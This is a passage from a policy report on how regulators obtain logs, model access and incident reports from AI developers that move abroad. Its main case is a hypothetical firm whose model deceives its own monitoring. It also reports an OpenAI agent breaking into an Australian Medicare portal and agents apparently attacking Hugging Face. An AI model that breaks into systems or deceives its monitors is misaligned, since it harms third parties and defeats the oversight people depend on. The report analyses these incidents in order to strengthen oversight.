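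An agreement of this kind binds the company that signed it. It would normally survive a conversion and pass to the surviving company in a merger. In a transfer of assets, a buyer that had not signed could argue that it was not bound, unless the agreement required the seller to make any buyer accept the same terms. A state that negotiates with Larkfield should therefore ask for advance notice of a move and for a promise that covers successors. The state has the most bargaining power before it approves whatever the company wants.

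### When a move changes the supervisor

Some duties survive a move but come under a different authority. Under EU data protection law, a company with its main establishment in a member state deals mostly with that country's authority, known as the lead authority. If a company has no establishment in the EU, it has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it.

Italy's data protection authority began investigating ChatGPT in 2023. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, without moving its parent company, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became its lead authority. The Italian authority kept its case over earlier breaches. When it finished in December 2024, it passed the file to the Irish commission to examine any breaches that were continuing.

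In 2019 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded that a company's lead authority can change during an investigation, until the first authority makes its final decision. The company must actually have moved the relevant management to the new authority's country, so a new address alone would not be enough.

The AI Act leaves less room for such a change for frontier models. The European Commission alone enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Larkfield would have the same supervisor whether it based its European business in Dublin or Paris, or had no office in the EU. If it moved its parent company to a member state, it would no longer need an authorised representative, the person or firm inside the EU that a foreign provider must appoint to deal with the authorities. It could still influence which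 national authority takes the lead on its users' data, including logs of their conversations with its models.

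## Whether regulators can obtain records, model access and incident reports from abroad

After Larkfield's move, California officials want to read the logs of a model deceiving the company's monitoring, have someone independent test the model, and hear quickly if it deceives the monitoring again. The move affects the records most directly, because the model and the engineers are still in the United States.

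### Records that the subsidiary can open

In American courts, who can get a document matters more than where it is stored. In federal civil cases, a party has to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", even if they are on a server in another country. California's attorney general can also demand documents before filing a lawsuit by issuing an investigative subpoena, and can ask a court to enforce it.

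The San Francisco subsidiary is the easiest company to serve, but whether it controls the parent's logs depends partly on the court, because federal judges define control differently.

Some judges, particularly in New York, ask whether a company can get the documents in practice. Larkfield's engineer can open the logs from her desk, so under this test the subsidiary would almost certainly have to hand them over. In *Cooper Industries v. British Aerospace* (1984), a federal judge in New York ordered an American company that serviced British aircraft to produce documents held by its affiliate in England, because the company needed such documents for its everyday work. The judge remarked that otherwise every American company would keep its sensitive documents with a foreign affiliate.

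The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether the company has a legal right to demand the documents. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), it held that the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand did not control the files of the Swiss firm with the same name. Those firms were separate businesses that shared a brand, so Larkfield's subsidiary would have a weaker argument that it does not control its parent's records. But Larkfield's lawyers could write a contract that lets the engineers see the logs only with permission that the parent could withdraw at any time. The ruling does not bind California's state judges, though a company would cite it to them.

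A parent that used that contract to defeat a subpoena would also cut engineers off from the logs they need to find out why the model behaved as it did and fix the fault. Anything the engineers had already saved to a laptop in San Francisco would be in the subsidiary's possession on either test.

California could also serve legal papers on the parent, which still does business there. If the parent refused to comply, the attorney general would need a penalty that mattered to it, or help from its new home state.

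Regulators can't easily get help from another government in this kind of case. The 1970 Hague Evidence Convention lets courts in member countries collect evidence for each other in civil and commercial matters, but many members refuse or restrict American requests for documents before trial. Mutual legal assistance treaties cover crimes, while SB 53 has only civil penalties. AI safety regulators also have no equivalent to the standing agreement, with more than 120 signatories, under which securities regulators obtain records for one another.

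### Why the CLOUD Act gives little help

The CLOUD Act of 2018 was prompted by a dispute over data that Microsoft, an American company, kept abroad. In December 2013, federal prosecutors in a drug investigation obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in Dublin. Microsoft won the case in 2016, and the government appealed to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the case as moot after Congress passed the act.

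The act's rule on data stored abroad applies only to providers of communication or remote computing services, and only to the customer messages and records those providers control. Congress added the rule to a 1986 statute on stored communications and left most of that statute's limits in place. Investigators generally still need a warrant to read messages, and they can't get one without evidence of a crime.

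The act might cover Larkfield's records of its users' conversations, if a court decided that a chatbot is the kind of service the act applies to. It would not cover a risk assessment that Larkfield's staff wrote for its directors, because that is not a customer's communication. The act was not meant to give regulators a general right to read a company's internal files.

Prosecutors have one way round this if Larkfield rents its email from an American cloud company. With a warrant, they could get Larkfield's internal messages from the cloud company without asking Larkfield. Langdock's customers worried about something similar. But the warrant depends on a criminal case, so an official who only suspects that Larkfield filed a report late cannot use one.

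### When another country forbids disclosure

A blocking statute can make it illegal for Larkfield to give California the documents it demands. France passed one in 1968 and widened it in 1980. It forbids people to hand over economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings, unless a treaty or another French law allows it. Individuals risk six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and companies risk a fine of €90,000. Prosecutions are very rare. In the best-known case, France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer in 2007. Since 2022, companies have had to tell a government office about foreign requests, and the office advises them within a month on whether the statute applies.

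China's rule is broader. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids any organisation or person in China from giving any data stored there, however ordinary, to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence.

The US Supreme Court considered the French statute in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987). A French light aircraft had crashed in Iowa, and the injured people sued its two state-owned makers. The makers said French law stopped them from producing documents and that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague convention. The justices held that the convention was optional and that a foreign statute could not take away an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. They told judges to weigh five things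 first:

- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- whether refusal would harm American interests more than disclosure would harm the other country's.

Most of these would weigh against Larkfield. The logs are the main evidence, California is asking about a single incident, and engineers in San Francisco created the records. The engineer could describe what she saw, but her memory is a poor substitute for the logs. Larkfield would have a better argument if California asked for every safety record since the company's founding, or if the company had trained the model abroad after the move.

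The Ninth Circuit added two considerations in *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992): the hardship that obeying would cause, and whether the company was likely to obey. A company in Beijing had refused to tell an American creditor about its assets, citing Chinese secrecy law. The judges thought the company would probably keep refusing, but they still upheld a penalty of $10,000 a day.

So if Larkfield moved to China, a judge in San Francisco could order it to produce the logs while officials in Beijing forbade it to. The judge would count the risk of Chinese punishment in Larkfield's favour but would not have to excuse it from producing them. Larkfield would also have to explain why the logs were in China. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court was lenient with a Swiss company that had tried in good faith to get its government's permission, but left room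 for harsher treatment of a company that had deliberately sought a foreign ban on disclosure.

If Larkfield moved to France instead, it could use the French statute to refuse requests from California regulators, because the statute is directed at foreign authorities. It could hardly use the statute against the European Commission, which enforces EU law, so it could still have to answer the Commission's requests.

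The United States can create the same conflict. Lutnick's June 2026 order applied to every foreign national, including European Commission officials. If the Commission had ordered Anthropic to let them test Fable 5 that month, the company could not have obeyed both orders without an American licence. The Commission did not get its enforcement powers until August, so the conflict did not arise.

### Access to a model from Brussels

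The EU AI Act relies on documents and remote testing, and most of its procedure works without anyone visiting the developer.

Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative to keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years and give the AI Office what it needs to check compliance. Larkfield therefore can't take that documentation out of the EU by moving its own records. But technical documentation explains how a company built and tested a model, and doesn't normally include the raw logs or the messages in which staff argued about them.

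Under Article 54, officials can deal with the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The resignation gives the AI Office an early warning but removes its only contact inside the EU when it most needs one.

Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can then directly request the documentation that the act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The developer or its representative "shall supply" the information within the period the Commission sets. Lawyers can respond on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for mistakes.

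If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) or other means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this access as the most significant part of the power.

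The detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go further than the article's wording suggests. They cover access to the model's weights and the computers that host it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. Without that power, Larkfield could watch the tests and prepare for the next one.

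| Step | Does it work remotely? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes; the representative keeps a copy in the EU | It leaves out most internal messages and raw logs |
| Written questions | Yes | The answers may be incomplete |
| Testing through an interface | Yes | The company may connect a different version of the model |
| Reading source code | Yes, over a secure connection | The company may be running different code |
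| Questioning engineers | Only if they agree to a call | The company may choose who speaks |
| Searching an office or data centre | No | EU officials cannot search premises in San Francisco |

Giving evaluators the same access as employees makes it harder for a company to show them a tamer model than the one its staff use, because the evaluators can compare the two. They still have to trust the company to give them everything its employees have.

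Articles 91 and 92 contain no power to enter premises. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes powers to enter premises and interview people in Article 75a, but these apply to AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. If Larkfield had an office in Dublin, inspectors might visit it to ask about the chatbot, but few of the company's safety engineers would be there.

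### The Commission's first requests

Before August 2026 the Commission relied on companies to offer access to their models. In May OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. British officials were already testing Mythos, although the United Kingdom had no law like the AI Act.

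The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The second date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday, possibly because Commissioner Henna Virkkunen posted about the requests online that weekend.

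One set of requests asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the AI Office's informal talks. The Commission confirmed the total on 1 September but refused to name the recipients or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

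It is slightly unclear whether the August letters were binding. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". A company can ignore a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, though it risks a fine if it gives a false reply. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and Mondaq treats the requests as legally binding. A company that wanted to delay could still argue that the title made a reply optional.

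OpenAI and Anthropic did not test the Commission's ability to obtain information from abroad, since both had signed the EU's code of practice and have many European customers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in November that the largest companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. It is unclear from her remark whether the Chinese companies replied. They would be a better test because they have less to lose in Europe.

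The Commission asked the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents in October and sent more questions on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether any incidents had affected organisations in Europe. It was assessing both companies' replies when Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might begin in December or January. The Commission has therefore been able to get answers from companies abroad, but it has no easy way to check that they are complete.

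The European Commission is trying to depend less on AI companies. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments for advanced models and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. These environments would give it a place to run tests, but it would still need the developer to supply the model.

### Audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require audits by private firms, which have no official powers and get their access through contracts with developers. They are better suited than state officials to working abroad because they can travel to a developer's new home country, read the safety records there and question staff without asking a foreign government to open an investigation.

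Illinois could have trouble checking the work of Larkfield's auditor if the auditor kept its papers in a country with a strict blocking statute. For more than a decade, American inspectors could not verify the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York because China kept them from examining the accountants' working papers. China gave them full access in 2022, after Congress passed a law threatening to end the listings. Illinois could avoid part of this problem by requiring the auditor to keep a full copy of its papers in the United States.

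Other states have been reluctant to go this far. CSIS reports that California's legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require one but is not close to approval. If a court decided that the Illinois audit duty applied only to companies active in the state, a developer that did not want to be audited would find it easier to avoid Illinois than to move abroad.

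### Incident deadlines and what starts them

When the deadline for reporting an incident begins matters more than its length, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the EU code counts from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that does not look for incidents may therefore go for months before its deadline begins. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

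Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the companies had been sending the Commission incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture because the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

Incident reports also depend on the developer deciding that an event must be reported. California's list covers only a few kinds of incident, most of which require death, injury or a catastrophe. In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that is still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That reading is sensible for safety, since authorities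 would want to know about an escape. But the Act's wording leaves room for a company to argue otherwise, and one that has moved abroad to avoid regulators would probably choose the narrower reading and not report the event.

### The Medicare portal

Australian officials learned in 2026 how much their access to information from abroad depends on the developer. OpenAI was already a foreign company to them, with its records and engineers abroad, even though it had not changed its legal home.

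Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

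OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September its security team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. The team wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

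It took OpenAI 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. No reporting deadline that begins with discovery would have shortened the first period. The second was longer than any of the other jurisdictions' deadlines would have allowed if they had applied to this breach:

| Rule | Deadline, counting from 12 August |
|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
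| California, 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI's actual notice | 10 September |

California's rule would probably not have covered the breach even if it had happened there, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report it either. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but OpenAI did not hold the Medicare data and found no sign that the agent had reached personal records. The country's critical infrastructure law requires the operator of the affected system to report, not the intruder. Australian criminal law forbids unauthorised access to restricted data but does not require an intruder to disclose it. The offences also depend on intention, which is hard to prove when no person told the agent to break in.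 In October the government was still considering whether the hack had broken any law.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to give even partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him calling the company's notices "our voluntary actions". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to attend, and an Australian committee has no practical way to make someone in California appear.

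Once Services Australia had the email, it could do some checking itself. Its penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses, helped confirm the vulnerability within five days. But only OpenAI had the agent's instructions and the record of its reasoning, so the government needed the company to explain why the agent had done it.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that monitoring matters at least as much as a deadline. Kwon said the company had begun to watch training runs in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet access, and had been able to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The company also said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old data, using some 7,000 processors. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

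Most companies would not choose to spend heavily on looking for their own mistakes, particularly if finding one started a legal deadline for reporting it. Legislators could require developers to monitor their AI agents, or count the deadline from the day a competent developer would have noticed the problem. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A foreign developer could still ignore this duty, but it could no longer claim that a late report was voluntary.

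### Whistleblowers in the origin state

When a company stays silent, an employee may be the regulator's only source. Larkfield's engineer in San Francisco knows that a model deceived the company's monitoring, and she could still tell a regulator there if Larkfield moved its records to another country.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. That channel is of limited use if the directors who receive a report are hiding the incident. The state's general labour law also protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

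An employee in California may worry about copying the logs because they are the parent company's trade secrets. Federal law gives her immunity from trade secret claims if she discloses them in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation. A blocking statute in the company's new home state might still forbid the disclosure, but that country could not easily punish her in California, though it might if she travelled there.

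Other places offer less certain protection. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act, unlike most of the laws and bills it compared, has no whistleblower provision, so employees in New York would have to rely on the state's general law. The EU's AI Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers that anyone with an internet connection can use. EU law also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a European court could probably do little for an engineer whom Larkfield had fired in San Francisco.

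Where the safety staff work may therefore matter more to California than where the parent company is. If Larkfield hired its next safety team in the new home state, those employees would know about incidents that their colleagues in San Francisco did not. California's labour law would probably not protect them, and a blocking statute could make it a crime for them to send the logs to the attorney general.

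## What regulators can do when a company abroad refuses

Suppose Larkfield also sells the deceptive model in Europe. California and the European Commission both demand the logs, and both fine the foreign parent when it doesn't reply, but the parent ignores the fines too. Officials then have to find something in their own territory that Larkfield values, because a court in its new home state will probably not collect the money for them.

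### Why courts do not collect foreign fines

Courts still generally refuse to enforce another country's penal laws, a rule Chief Justice John Marshall stated for the US Supreme Court in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Court explained that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong against the public instead of compensating a private person. A fine for withholding safety records is penal by that test. English courts also refuse to enforce foreign taxes, because collecting them would let a foreign government exercise its authority in England.

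Treaties on court judgments mostly do not change the rule. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which the EU and the UK have joined, covers civil and commercial matters but excludes tax, customs and administrative matters. The United States has signed it but not ratified it. California and New York have adopted a model statute on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and penalties.

California could have trouble enforcing penalties even in other US states. The Constitution requires each state to honour the others' court judgments, but the Supreme Court recognises an exception for penal ones. In 2011 Nevada's highest court relied on that exception when it refused to enforce a Californian judgment for civil penalties over a billboard in Oakland.

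A foreign court may still enforce a judgment that compensates victims, so a family harmed by a Larkfield model might collect money where the attorney general could not. EU countries have agreed to enforce the Commission's fines, so the Commission could collect from Larkfield's parent company if it moved to Ireland. If the parent moved to Singapore instead, the Commission could collect only if Larkfield had assets in the EU.

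### Fines in the AI laws

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers during it.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the act's rules, withholds information or gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

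The American penalties are much smaller. California's attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on the violation's severity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If Larkfield had an annual turnover of $2 billion, the EU could fine it up to $60 million. California would have to prove at least 60 violations to reach that amount, and it is unclear under the statute whether a report that stays missing for months counts as one violation or many.

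California's SB 53 does not expressly give officials the power to take a model off the market, though the attorney general might ask for an injunction under the state's general law against unlawful business practices. New York's registration rule comes closer to giving officials that power, because it bars large developers from operating there without a current disclosure statement.

### Seizing assets and fining affiliates

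The simplest way to collect a fine is to take the company's property. A developer with no office in Europe may still be owed subscription fees by customers there. If a bank in Paris pays the developer every month for a subscription, a French court could order the bank to pay the state instead. This would work until the developer began asking for payment in advance or selling through a reseller abroad.

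The parent still owns the California subsidiary that employs the engineers. With a judgment against the parent, the attorney general could try to seize the parent's shares in that subsidiary, which would worry the directors far more than a $1 million penalty.

A regulator can wait years for payment even when a company has plenty of property it could seize. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. Its fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies such as Meta and TikTok, which have large Irish offices, can appeal first. The unpaid money therefore mostly reflects slow litigation and is little evidence of whether the companies would defy a final ruling.

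A regulator needs a legal reason to hold a local affiliate responsible before fining it. California may have one if the San Francisco subsidiary trained the models and so counts as a developer itself. The Commission would find this harder because Article 101 applies to providers, so it does not let the Commission fine Larkfield's authorised representative for the parent's refusal. EU competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiaries as a single business, but it is unclear whether judges would read the AI Act the same way.

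### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them by face. The company told reporters that it had no premises or customers in the EU and was not subject to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). Regulators disagreed and fined it.

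| Regulator | Fine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in the courts in late 2026 |
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Regulator failed to collect |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million | Regulator failed to collect |
| France, 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the first order | No known payment |
| Netherlands, announced September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continuing | Regulator did not expect payment |

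The second French fine came from a penalty of €100,000 a day, which began after Clearview missed a two-month deadline. The company sent no proof that it had complied, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. The Dutch regulator said it did not expect to be paid either, DutchNews (2024) reported. Clearview lost its right to appeal the Dutch decision because it did not object in time, but losing that right hardly matters to a company that does not intend to pay.

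Clearview challenged the British fine, and a tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the UK's Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. The UK version of the GDPR covers foreign companies whose work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. According to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting data for later use. The law can also cover a company whose customers do the monitoring.

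The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). It had apparently not ruled by early December. Clearview argues that the law covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that Clearview also says an accompanying order to delete British people's data would put it out of business. If the Commissioner wins, a lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified. If it was, he would then have to collect it from a company in New York.

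Clearview has complied more readily in the United States, its home country. After a lawsuit in Illinois, it stopped collecting images from the state and blocked searches of its residents. A British Columbia judge cited this when her court upheld a similar order against the company, and she saw no reason why Clearview could not do the same for her province, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*. Clearview evidently had the technical means to comply, and an American court could compel it to do so.

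### Action against managers

When a company has no assets to seize, a regulator can try to hold the people who run it personally liable. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could fine Clearview's directors personally. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Some data protection breaches are crimes in Austria, and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures that privacy regulators lack. Executives who risk arrest when they travel to Austria have a reason to comply with its law even if the company has no money there.

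So far this is only a complaint, and prosecutors would have to decide to bring charges. A criminal complaint would also be harder to use against Larkfield, because the penalties in the EU AI Act and SB 53 fall on the developer, and neither law makes it a crime for a director to withhold a safety record. Prosecutors would need evidence of an ordinary offence, such as fraud or hacking. A government can also impose an exit ban on a company's founders, but only while they are still in the country.

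### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan is an American internet forum with no staff or equipment in the UK. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demanded information from it in 2025 under the Online Safety Act and got no answer. In August Ofcom threatened a fine of £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington that month, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights. In October Ofcom imposed the fine, the first under the act.

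Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' lawsuit against Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, on 15 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. Ofcom would probably have to enforce any British judgment in the United States, and the forums could defend themselves then.

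Both sides claimed to have won. Ofcom said the court had acknowledged its right to investigate. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, took Judge Contreras's remarks to mean that a court would be unreceptive if Ofcom tried to collect. Contreras did not decide that question, but Byrne is probably right, given the rule against enforcing foreign penalties.

By then 4chan owed £520,000. When Ofcom sent payment details again, Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of parliament on 20 October that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, "there will be a point at which we have to accept" that the money is lost. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) called this an admission of defeat.

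Companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the act since March 2025. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a political blog as saying that four of the sites had blocked British users and three were carrying on unchanged. The number of unpaid fines therefore understates Ofcom's effect, since some of the sites that did not pay changed their conduct or left. In September one pornography provider introduced age checks, and Ofcom (2026) fined it £700,000 for not having them earlier and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information.

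Large companies with British businesses behave differently. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's information demands in the High Court and lost on 30 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). The judges held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, as long as its decision is rational, and that a company complaining of the burden must prove the extra cost. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that, in a separate telecoms case, Meta admitted giving Ofcom inaccurate answers and settled for a £450,000 fine.

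### Orders to app stores, payment firms and hosts

A regulator that cannot reach the company can act through local firms that serve it, without the company's cooperation. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising firms to stop dealing with a website, or to order internet providers and app stores to block it.

Ordering app stores to remove Larkfield's chatbot would keep out many new users, but it would not affect a bank that connects its own software directly to the model. An order to payment firms would affect both kinds of customer. An order to a cloud host would help only if the host ran the model or stored a copy of it.

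A request is weaker than an order because the company receiving it can decide whether to comply. In June 2025 Germany asked Apple and Google to remove the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from their app stores over concerns about data safety. The two American companies then had to judge whether DeepSeek was breaking the law.

### American measures against foreign regulators

The US government has begun to protect its companies from foreign regulators. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines on American technology companies. Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices* reports that he has repeatedly called European fines on American companies discriminatory and unfair. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's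 online content rules, from entering the country.

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further by removing foreign regulators' immunity from lawsuits when they try to censor Americans. The people targeted could then sue the regulators in federal court. Contreras told 4chan to wait until Ofcom came to America, but under either bill 4chan might not have to wait. Both bills were still proposals when Byrne described them in October 2026.

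Their sponsors worry about censorship. A European order to hand over test results does not censor anyone, though a developer might argue that a duty to publish a safety framework forces it to speak. Larkfield would also have a weaker claim to protection after moving, because its parent would no longer be an American company. The Californian subsidiary might still qualify, but the Commission would address its fines to the parent. The US administration might also be reluctant to defend a company that had just left the country.

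### Italy's block on DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and, two days after its request, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The British case against Clearview, by contrast, has lasted more than four years.

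DeepSeek later dealt with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which accused it of failing to warn users properly that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case on 16 December 2025 after DeepSeek made binding commitments, including permanent warnings in Italian and work to reduce the number of false answers. The company had 90 days to carry them out, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

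It is hard to say how much the block contributed to this. The commitments required little of DeepSeek, which may have accepted them to avoid another dispute. The second case also depended on Italians using the chatbot, which suggests the block had not kept all of them out. Still, DeepSeek had denied in January that it was subject to European law, and by December it was making promises to an Italian authority.

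South Korea got a quicker result by agreement. DeepSeek admitted in February 2025 that it had not fully considered the country's privacy rules, and new downloads stopped, according to The News International's *DeepSeek under 'threat', faces growing scrutiny from government regulators*. Downloads resumed in April after the company changed its privacy policy. Officials in both countries had leverage because DeepSeek wanted users there.

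### How far these cases apply to AI safety

Today's leading developers are more likely to behave like Meta, which contests demands in court and complies if it loses, than like 4chan or Clearview. Unlike 4chan and Clearview, OpenAI and Anthropic have European businesses to protect, and they both answered the Commission's questions in 2026.

However, a frontier developer could end up in a position like Clearview's if it sold only to its own government. Clearview's clients are police forces, the military and other security agencies, nearly all of them outside Europe, so European regulators have almost no sales to threaten.

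Ofcom can also check compliance more easily than an AI safety regulator can. Its staff can open a pornography site and see whether it asks for proof of age, but officials in Brussels cannot tell from a chatbot's answers whether Larkfield has recorded every incident or told its directors about a failed test. A company can obey a privacy or content order with little further contact with the regulator, while most safety duties require it to keep supplying information.

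### When refusing pays

The earlier comparison between complying and evading left out fines. With fines included, refusing pays when

C > M + pV + kF.

As before, C and M are the yearly costs of complying and evading, V is the profit from the market, and p is the chance of losing it. F is the fine, and k is the chance that the regulator both imposes and collects it.

Suppose again that Larkfield makes $200 million a year in the EU and that evasion costs it $5 million. The largest possible fine is $60 million. The table compares an EU that is certain to collect that fine with one that cannot collect anything.

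| Yearly cost of complying | Fine certain to be collected | Fine impossible to collect |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Refusing never pays | Refusing pays if the chance of exclusion is below 5% |
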